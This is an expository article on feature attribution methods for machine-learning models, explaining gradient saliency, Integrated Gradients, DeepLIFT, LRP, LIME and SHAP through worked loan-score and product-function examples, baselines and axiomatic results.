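# LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency as explanations of what a model computes

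## The model as a function, and what a feature attribution is

Feature attribution methods are meant to explain single predictions of machine-learning models, and people use them mostly because the models are too large to read. Given a model and one input, a method returns a number for each part of the input, intended to measure how much that part mattered to the prediction. The best-known methods are gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, which use the rate at which the output changes as the input changes; LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input; and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff.

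We can treat a trained model as a function f that takes an input x and returns a number. Training determines f by adjusting the model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. A lender's model might take an applicant's record (income, debts, missed payments, years at the current address) and return a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. This definition applies whether the model is a formula with four coefficients, a collection of decision trees or a neural network.

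The image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) was trained on 1.2 million photographs and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. Explaining such a network requires first picking a class, which gives a function from images to one number. That number can be either the class's raw score or its probability, which the network's last step computes by converting all the scores into values that sum to one. The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog score rose or because the scores for other classes fell, so an attribution for the probability need not match one for the score. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses the raw scores when generating images to represent a class.

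A feature is one part of the input that receives its own number. In the loan record, the natural features are the columns. In a picture, they could be the pixels, but a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, and each colour pixel enters the network as three values. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches and scores the patches. For text it scores words, even where the classifier itself works on numerical codes that mean nothing to a reader. The choice of features limits what an attribution can express. The paper gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint is spread over the whole picture, so a list of important patches can't convey that it is the cue.

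*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines attribution formally. An attribution of the prediction at x, relative to a baseline input x′, is a list (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of feature xi to f(x). This leaves "contribution" undefined, and methods differ mostly in how they define it. When the features are pixels, people usually draw the list as a saliency map, a picture laid over the original image that is bright where the numbers are large.

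*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives one adult woman travelling third class a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female has a large positive contribution, third class a negative one, and being an adult a slightly negative one. The model is a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known. After taking logarithms, its formula has a separate term for each feature, so anyone can read off the contributions, but most models can't be split into separate terms like this.

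### Baselines and completeness

The Titanic numbers account for the rise from 32% to 67%, and someone had to choose 32% as the starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blaming a cause generally means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A baseline is the input, or the distribution of inputs, that represents the absence of the cause. For object recognition, they suggest a black image, for which they take the prediction to be neutral. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists other common choices: a row of zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image.

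The choice of comparison affects the attribution even when the model's formula is known and the applicant stays the same. Suppose a loan score is 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments, with income in thousands. An applicant who earns 40 and has missed three payments scores 490. If the average applicant earns 50, has missed one payment and scores 570, our applicant is 80 points below average, 20 because of the lower income and 60 because of the two extra missed payments. Someone who earns 30 and has also missed three payments scores 470. Compared with that person, our applicant is 20 points ahead, all because of income, and missed payments contribute nothing to the difference.

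In each comparison the contributions add up to the difference in score (−20 − 60 = −80, and 20 + 0 = 20). This property is completeness:

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′)

Game theorists call completeness "efficiency". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, imposes the same kind of condition and calls it "local accuracy". Some methods don't satisfy completeness. A gradient map, for example, ranks pixels by their influence on the score, but its values need not add up to any particular total. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a sanity check on how a method accounts for the score. They consider it most clearly desirable when people use the score as a quantity, such as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data.

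Completeness is a weak check, though, because it fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the features. In the loan example, attributing all 80 points of the shortfall to income would pass. That division looks absurd because the formula has a separate term for each feature.

### A product of two features

When a function is not a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, the right way to divide its output among the features is not obvious. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

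Changing x1 from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x1 gets a credit of 1. The same test gives x2 a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2, although the output is only 1. If we instead start from the baseline, where both inputs are 0, raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so the credits add up to 0. The output depends on both inputs jointly, as a rectangle's area depends on its width and height, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

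The source of the trouble is an interaction: an effect on the output that depends on two or more features together and belongs to none of them alone. With two features there is a simple way to measure it. Take the effect of changing both features and subtract the effects of changing each by itself:

[f(1, 1) − f(0, 0)] − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] − [f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] = 1

So the interaction is the entire output. There is nothing else to divide.

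Interactions can also leave relevant features with no credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider the logical expression (1 OR 1), which is true. If either value alone is hidden, the other still guarantees that the result is true. A method that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both features zero, although together they determine the result.

Splitting the product's output equally between the two features is a convention, though it seems a reasonable one because they play the same part. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend equal shares for interactions in general, on the ground that the interaction would not exist without every feature in it. Both features are needed for the output, but that doesn't show that each supplied half of it. The symmetry also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use this same function to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong,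 and they move the baseline to (1, 0). The input and the baseline then differ only in x2, and it is hard to see why x1 should get any credit.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

A feature attribution is local, meaning that it concerns one prediction. This hardly matters for a linear model such as the loan score, where a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points for every applicant. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, points out that a linear model has a single list of coefficients that applies to every sample. A complex model has no such short summary, but its behaviour at a particular input may still be simple enough to describe, and local methods make use of this.

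Global importance measures score features over a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for a single input but not globally, or the reverse. A past bankruptcy may have little global importance to a lender's model because few applicants have one, yet still decide the outcome for those who do. In the product function, x1 matters a good deal over many inputs, but its value makes no difference where x2 is 0.

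Some global measures also divide up a quantity other than the model's output for one input. SAGE, a relative of SHAP that Sarpong and Commey include as a boundary case, divides the model's predictive performance over the dataset among the features. A feature could change many predictions and still score low on SAGE if those changes did not make the predictions more accurate.

### Four things a person may want explained

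Philosophers call the thing that an explanation is about its explanandum. Someone who asks for an explanation of a loan model could have any of these in mind:

- this output (why did this applicant score 490?)
- the function as a whole (how does the score depend on income, across every possible applicant?)
- the internal process (what does the program do between reading the record and returning the score?)
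- the part of the world that the data describe (why do people who have missed payments go on to default?)

Researchers offer attributions as answers to the question about this output, but readers often use them to answer the other questions, and the method papers sometimes encourage this.

The step from one output to the whole function is the smallest. Ribeiro and colleagues take it explicitly when they propose showing a user several representative predictions, each with its explanation, so that the user can judge the model overall. This generalises from a sample and carries the usual risk that the sample leaves something out.

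Sundararajan and colleagues describe the aim of attribution as understanding a network's input-output behaviour. They require two networks that give the same output for every input to receive identical attributions, even if they are implemented differently. An attribution that meets this requirement cannot distinguish between internal processes that compute the same function. For example, it cannot show whether a program multiplies x1 by x2 or looks the answer up in a table.

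A list of important features can help us understand the world if the model has picked up something real. Reading the list as information about the world is probably the most tempting interpretation, because it looks so much like a finding. Lundberg and Lee write that correctly interpreting a model's output "supports understanding of the process being modeled". Ribeiro and colleagues have a good example of a model that hadn't picked up something real. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the held-out test examples. For one post, LIME's list of important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The list is worthless as information about atheism, but it is valuable as information about the classifier, since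 it shows that the 94% was no reason to trust it.

Sarpong and Commey draw a related distinction between attribution and causation. They say that most attribution methods compute associations relative to chosen reference data, and that the results support causal conclusions only under assumptions, rarely stated in studies, about how the data were generated.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest idea behind these methods comes from game theory. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) records that Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as a way to assess a player's prospects in a game with many players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with applying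 the idea to single predictions in 2010, with the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed saliency maps for a deep image classifier from its gradients, and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010. LIME followed in 2016. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP and argued that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of one additive form. Integrated Gradients appeared the same year, with a formula that economists already knew as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs.

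### No method without assumptions

The survey by Sarpong and Commey, a preprint of July 2026 that draws on 105 works, puts its conclusion in one sentence: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They sort the assumptions into five choices, of which any given method makes one or more:

- a value function, which says what counts as the model's prediction when only some features are known
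- a reference, which is their word for the baseline
- a path from the baseline to the input
- a perturbation distribution, which says which altered inputs count as nearby
- a conservation rule, which says what quantity to preserve while passing credit backwards through a network

The claim follows from how the methods define importance, so it doesn't need an experiment. The product function x1 · x2 illustrates it, because the inputs have no fixed shares of the output until somebody chooses a baseline and a rule for dividing it. As a result, methods disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

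They also say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. This seems right about the two loan comparisons, which are both true and concern different people. But some attributions are better than others. A program can fail to compute the quantity that its method defines, and a method can be wrong for the question. For example, an applicant who wants to know why she fell short of the average gets no help from a comparison with someone who earns less than she does.

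## Gradients: sensitivity at a point and change from a baseline

In the previous section's loan score, 500 + 2 × income − 30 × missed payments, the sensitivity to missed payments is −30, because each further missed payment lowers the score by 30 points. The contribution of missed payments to the applicant's shortfall against the average is −60, because she has missed two more payments than average. In a linear formula, a contribution is the sensitivity multiplied by the distance from the baseline, so confusing the two does little harm. In a neural network, however, a feature can have a sensitivity of zero and still account for the whole output.

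Gradient methods start from sensitivities because these take little computation in a neural network. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi is the rate at which the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these rates. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, works from the output back through the layers and finds the rate for every pixel in one pass. However, people usually want a saliency map to show contributions, and most of the methods below are attempts to derive contributions from sensitivities.

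### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by replacing the network, in the neighbourhood of one image x0, with a linear function:

f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w is the gradient of f at x0

Each weight in w then acts like a coefficient in the loan formula. A colour pixel has three values and so three weights, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). This hides the sign, so increasing a bright pixel's value may lower the score.

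For the product f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, the rate of change with respect to x1 is x2, and the rate of change with respect to x2 is x1, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). These numbers are correct as sensitivities, since raising x1 to 1.01 raises the output to 1.01. They fail as contributions because they add up to 2, while the output is 1.

The linear approximation to the product x1x2 near (1, 1) is x1 + x2 − 1. At (1.01, 1.01) it gives 1.02, while the true value is 1.0201. At (2, 2) it gives 3 instead of 4, and at (0, 0) it gives −1 instead of 0. The approximation is therefore very accurate for small changes, but it fails to predict the output without the features, which is what contributions are about.

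### Saturation

The plain gradient can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and most image networks apply it, or a similar function, after every layer. This f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Yet x is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

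The zero correctly describes the effect of a small change in the feature, but not how much the feature contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues rule out such a zero by requiring that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. They call this requirement "sensitivity", though in the terms used here it concerns contributions.

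Classifiers flatten out in a similar way when they are confident. The probability of the right class can't rise much above 0.99, so no single pixel has much effect on it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that for very confident predictions both the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) and its gradient are close to zero, so noise left over from training can easily dominate the gradient. This is a problem because people often want confident predictions explained.

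### Patches for the plain gradient

**Gradient times input** multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi

A slope doesn't reflect how much of a feature is present, so gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the idea to practitioners' habit of debugging linear models by looking at coefficient times value. For the loan applicant, the method gives 2 × 40 = 80 for income and −30 × 3 = −90 for missed payments, which together with the constant 500 make up her score of 490. The method therefore does have a baseline, an input of all zeros, which here means someone with no income and no missed payments. On the product it gives (1, 1), no better than the plain gradient, and on the saturated function it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

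**SmoothGrad** deals with noise. Saliency maps tend to look speckled, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, report that researchers generally blame sharp fluctuations in the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix has a construction that makes it easy to see how a gradient can fluctuate when the function hardly does. Add a tiny, fast ripple ε · sin(mx) to a function. The function's value changes by at most ε, but its slope changes by up to m · ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, no output moves by more than a thousandth, and slopes move by as much as 10. SmoothGrad averages such ripples away. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the mean of the gradients:

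ai = average of ∂f/∂xi at x + noise

SmoothGrad adds a parameter, the amount of noise. For the saturated function at x = 2, the slope is 1 when the noise pushes x below 1 and 0 otherwise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, x falls below 1 about 2% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives 0.16. Neither number is the contribution of x, which is 1. For the product, the noise averages out and SmoothGrad still gives (1, 1).

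**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualization technique, passes the signal back if the signal itself is positive, but it works badly on networks without max-pooling layers (layers that keep only the largest value in each small region). To fix this, guided backpropagation applies both conditions and sets the signal to zero if either fails.

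The remedy throws away evidence against a class. Take f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) at (2, 1). The gradient is (1, −1). The signal that reaches the second ReLU on the way back is −1, so guided backpropagation deletes it and returns (1, 0), as if x2 had no influence on an output that it lowers by 1. Wang and colleagues list this blindness to negative influence as a clear drawback. Saturation remains as well, because a ReLU that is off at the input still blocks everything. And the result is no longer the gradient of f, or of any function that anyone has written down, which makes it hard to say what the numbers measure. (A later section covers the randomization tests that check whether maps of this kind depend on what the network has learned.)

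**Grad-CAM** gives up on single pixels. It is for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. The last such layer produces a stack of coarse maps A1, …, AK, each recording where some pattern turned up. An earlier method, CAM, formed a weighted sum of these maps, but it could get the weights only from networks built with a particular pooling layer. Grad-CAM obtains weights for other networks from the gradient:

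wk = average over all positions of ∂f/∂Ak

map = ReLU(w1 · A1 + … + wK · AK)

Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the region is highlighted. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1 and the final ReLU sets it to zero, so Grad-CAM also shows only evidence in favour. The weights are still slopes at a single point, and they shrink if the layers above have saturated.

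### Integrated Gradients

All the fixes above evaluate slopes at the input or very near it. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, which gives the total change in the model's output. Similarly, a stopped car's speedometer reads zero however far the car has come, but adding up its speed over the whole trip gives the distance.

For a function of one variable, the fundamental theorem of calculus says exactly this: the total change f(x) − f(x′) is the integral of the slope from x′ to x. With several features we first need a route. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x,

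γ(t) = x′ + t · (x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1

so that every feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value at a steady rate. By the chain rule, the output at each moment changes at the rate

(x1 − x1′) · ∂f/∂x1 + … + (xn − xn′) · ∂f/∂xn

where each slope is the one at the current point γ(t). This rate is already a sum with one term per feature. Integrating each term separately gives that feature's attribution:

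IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (γ(t)) dt, over t from 0 to 1

Completeness holds because the terms add up to the output's rate of change along the line, and their integrals therefore add up to the total change, f(x) − f(x′).

For the saturated function with baseline 0 and input 2, the line is γ(t) = 2t. The function's slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire output.

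For the product x1x2 at the input (1, 1), the line from baseline (0, 0) is (t, t), with t running from 0 to 1. The slope in x1 is x2, which equals t on this line, and its integral is 1/2. The same holds for x2, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). With baseline (1, 0), the line is (1, t). Since x1 doesn't change, its attribution is 0. The slope in x2 is x1, which stays at 1, so the attribution of x2 is 1. The attribution for the same function and input is therefore (0, 1) with this baseline.

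In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the difference in score and increasing m if they don't. For example, with 20 points, their formula gives each feature of the product 0.525, for a total of 1.05 instead of 1. The check catches only arithmetic error, so it would pass for any baseline, sensible or not.

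The method has helped researchers find real faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This prompted the researchers to inspect the architecture, where they found that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it could not tell those atoms apart. An odd attribution also prompted a closer look at a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, in which the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

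### Choosing the baseline

Because each attribution includes the factor (xi − xi′), a black pixel gets zero attribution when the baseline is a black image, whatever the network does with that pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes a blackbird. The bird's black pixels could be decisive and still get zero attribution.

An attribution of zero for a black pixel is correct when the baseline is also black, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. But that comparison isn't useful, and a person looking at the map will take a dark region to mean that the network ignored it.

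Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the prediction. That isn't sufficient, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the altered picture. So the baseline should also carry no signal. They concede that an image of random noise meets this condition as well as a black image does, and note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. That is a reason to prefer black only if you already know that the network relies on edges.

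For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) is set to zeros. No word has that embedding, so the baseline isn't a possible text. The paper justifies this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the limit of unimportance.

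Others have tried to avoid the problem by using more than one baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white baseline, so that no pixel gets zero automatically. Erion and colleagues object that both images are unlike anything in the data, and instead average over baselines drawn from the training images. Other variants change the route from the baseline to the picture. One of these also changes the baseline, starting from a blurred copy of the picture instead of a black image and gradually sharpening it. Each variant addresses a slightly different question, and the right one depends on what the user wants to compare the picture with. A later section discusses the larger problem of what it means to remove a feature.

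### The uniqueness theorem and its repair

The route from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose the model computes the product of x1 and x2, and we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x1 first and then x2. The product stays at 0 while x1 rises, because x2 is still 0. All the change comes while x2 rises, so the attribution is (0, 1). Raising x2 first gives (1, 0). Both attributions sum to 1, as they must for any route, because the product rises from 0 to 1. Methods that accumulate slopes along a route in this way are called path methods.

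Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that the straight line is special. They first claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy four requirements:

- completeness
- linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions
- dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero
- implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function get the same attributions (a later section discusses whether this is desirable)

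They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For the product at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), this rules out the attributions (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Both steps turned out to be faulty. For the first, the paper relied on a theorem Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a joint project among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem makes assumptions that hold for costs but not for neural networks. It assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that it never falls when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input increases, so its attributions must be allowed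 to be negative, and this permits routes that double back.

An input can get a negative attribution even when the function never falls as that input rises. For the product, this happens on a route that starts at (0, 0), goes once round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Accumulating slopes along this route gives −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three requirements.

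Lundstrom and colleagues added a requirement called non-decreasing positivity. If the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. This excludes routes on which a feature reverses direction, and they proved that any method meeting all the requirements is an average over the remaining routes.

The second step failed because symmetry does not constrain how a method treats features with unequal values. Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can follow the straight line whenever symmetry applies and a different path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, found that strengthening the symmetry requirement wasn't enough. They succeeded by requiring that a change of units leave the attributions unchanged, so that a model gets the same ones whether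 a temperature is in Fahrenheit or Celsius. This forces the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline, and symmetry then makes that shape a straight line.

They also prove three characterizations that don't assume a single route from the start. Each combines general requirements with a more distinctive one:

- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values. The other requirements are linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and indifference to units.
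- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If the output responds at least as steeply to x2 as to x1 everywhere between baseline and input, x2 gets at least as much credit per unit of its change. (The full version also compares features across two different functions.) The other requirements are linearity, completeness and dummy, with a small addition for networks that contain ReLUs.
- **Credit by exponent.** For a product of powers, measured from the baseline, each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. A continuity condition extends the rule from such products to all functions that a Taylor series can represent.

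Under the rule about exponents, x1 and x2 each get half of x1 · x2, since both exponents are 1. For x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x1 and 1/101 to x2, whereas the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, splits it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive here. But Štrumbelj and Konenenko's defence of equal shares also applies, since the output is zero if either feature is zero, and we can't choose between these views on mathematical grounds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems better suited to cost sharing, where each dollar invested is like any other, and they think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

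The repaired theorems establish what a user commits to by choosing Integrated Gradients, but not which baseline to use, because they all take the baseline as given. A user who accepts all the axioms can still get (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1) for the product, depending on the baseline.

### Passing the score back through the layers

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) handle saturation differently. They treat the output, or its difference from a reference output, as a fixed total and distribute it backward, layer by layer, to the features.

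DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and compares each neuron's activity in the two runs. In its simplest form, it replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output between the runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturated function, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at x = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's ordinary slope at x = 2 is 0, but DeepLIFT uses (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 1/2. The two minus signs in the function's formula cancel, so the attribution is the feature's change of 2 multiplied by 1/2, which is 1, the same as Integrated Gradients gives.

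LRP starts with the model's output score and works backward, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions to its input. If a neuron has a relevance of 8, and two neurons below contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they get 6 and 2. A widely used version, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the divisor to keep the relevances from becoming too large when the contributions nearly cancel. LRP has no explicit baseline, but *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) groups it with DeepLIFT as a method of "discrete gradients", with the zero vector as LRP's reference point.

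These procedures look very different from differentiation, yet *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that ε-LRP and the simplest form of DeepLIFT both amount to backpropagation with a modified gradient. For one class of networks the modification disappears. Consider a network of ReLUs without bias terms, which are the constants that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs, and ignore ε. Write ci for a neuron's relevance divided by its activity. If a neuron with activity ai feeds neurons j through weights wij, the proportional rule gives it the relevance

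Ri = sum over j of (ai · wij / aj) · Rj

and dividing both sides by ai leaves

ci = sum over j of wij · cj

where the sum runs over the neurons that are on. This is the ordinary rule for backpropagating a gradient. At the output, c is the score divided by itself, or 1, which is also where backpropagation starts. So at the input layer ci is the gradient, and the relevance of feature xi is xi · ∂f/∂xi, gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey state the same condition for the equivalence.

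Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also equals gradient times input on these networks. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every activity by the same number without switching any ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero and averaging it changes nothing. So if several of these methods produce similar maps for a network close to this type, their agreement is weak evidence that the maps are right. Bias terms break the equivalence, as the two constants do in the saturated function.

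Slopes between distant points don't always obey the chain rule, so attributions computed from them can depend on how a network divides its function into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function but get different attributions from both DeepLIFT and LRP.

### What the methods assume about the function

Every method in this family needs slopes. A rule that approves a loan when the score reaches 480 has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. So the integrated slopes add up to 0 even when an applicant goes from refused to approved. Sundararajan and colleagues prove completeness only for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. Typical neural networks qualify, but decision trees don't, because their outputs change in jumps.

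Integrated Gradients can be undefined or unstable around a kink, even when the function is continuous. For max(x1, x2), the larger of two numbers, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink. The slopes are undefined at every point on that line, so the attribution does not exist, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note. Close to the kink, the attribution exists but is unstable, with the whole output attributed to x1 at (1.01, 1) and to x2 at (1, 1.01). Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can be oversensitive to the input in this way, and another class for which it can't.

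The method also requires features that can vary smoothly. Nobody can miss half a payment, but using that value is harmless because the loan formula accepts any number. The point halfway between the zero embedding and the embedding of "charles" doesn't correspond to any word, yet the method relies on the network's gradients there.

The plain gradient and other methods that use slopes at the input also require the function to be close to linear over the change the reader has in mind. This assumption is safe for a small change to a feature but poor for deleting the feature. Integrated Gradients avoids it by using gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the input, but that baseline must be meaningful.

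### Class scores that the probabilities don't depend on

There is one more problem, and it concerns which function to differentiate. An image classifier converts its raw class scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores:

pi = exp(fi) / (exp(f1) + … + exp(fC))

Srinivas and Fleuret observe that adding the same function g(x) to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score, and g can be any function.

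For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, with a "dog" score of x1 and a "cat" score of 0. Only x1 affects the output, and the gradient of the dog score is (1, 0). Now add 100 · x2 to both scores. The classifier gives the same probabilities as before for every input, but the gradient of the dog score is now (1, 100). A saliency map would show x2 as far more important than x1, even though x2 has no effect on the probabilities. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to the raw score, because it is linear and so adds the attributions for 100 · x2 to the original ones.

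The two dog scores are different functions, and the gradient describes each of them correctly. But people look at a saliency map to learn why the classifier chose "dog", and that choice depends only on the differences between scores. A partial remedy is to explain the probability, or the difference between two scores, since g cancels from both. However, gradients of probabilities have the saturation problem described above.

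Score gradients often outline the right object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class (technically, an unnormalized log-density). The gradient of a dog score would then point towards more typical dogs, rather than towards what separates dogs from cats. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some had an extra training term that brings this measure closer to the real distribution of images, and one had a term that pushes it away. They then replaced the pixels that each saliency map ranked least important and recorded how well accuracy held up. It held up best with maps from the networks trained to match the real distribution more closely, and worst with maps from the network trained to match it less.

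In their second, more telling experiment, they used gradients from all these networks to pick out unimportant pixels for a single ordinary network. The gradients of the better-aligned networks did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients. If a map made from another model beats the model's own map, much of what makes a map look good must come from the images. The experiment doesn't establish the density explanation, though. A simple penalty on large gradients, with no explicit reference to the distribution of images, worked about as well as the term designed for the purpose, so smoother gradients could partly explain the result.

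Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on score gradients if possible, and otherwise to use them only on networks trained with one of these terms. The better-aligned networks were somewhat less accurate, at 72.2% with the purpose-built term and 76.6% with the simple penalty, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

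## LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

LIME needs only the model's outputs, unlike gradient methods, which need slopes and access to the inside of the model. LIME changes the input many times, records the output each time and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula, called a surrogate model, imitates the original model near that one input, and its coefficients are the attribution.

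### The procedure

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad at all" a high probability of being positive. To explain this, LIME goes through the following steps:

1. Split the input into parts that can be present or absent. Here these are the four words, so the review becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). In a picture they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random. "Bad at all" is (0, 1, 1, 1). For pictures, LIME paints the missing patches grey.
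3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded outputs from the ones and zeros, using at most K parts.
6. Report the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimization. The explanation is the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

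where L measures how badly g imitates the model f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates they use

L = sum over copies of πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω is infinite for a surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program first selects K of them with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

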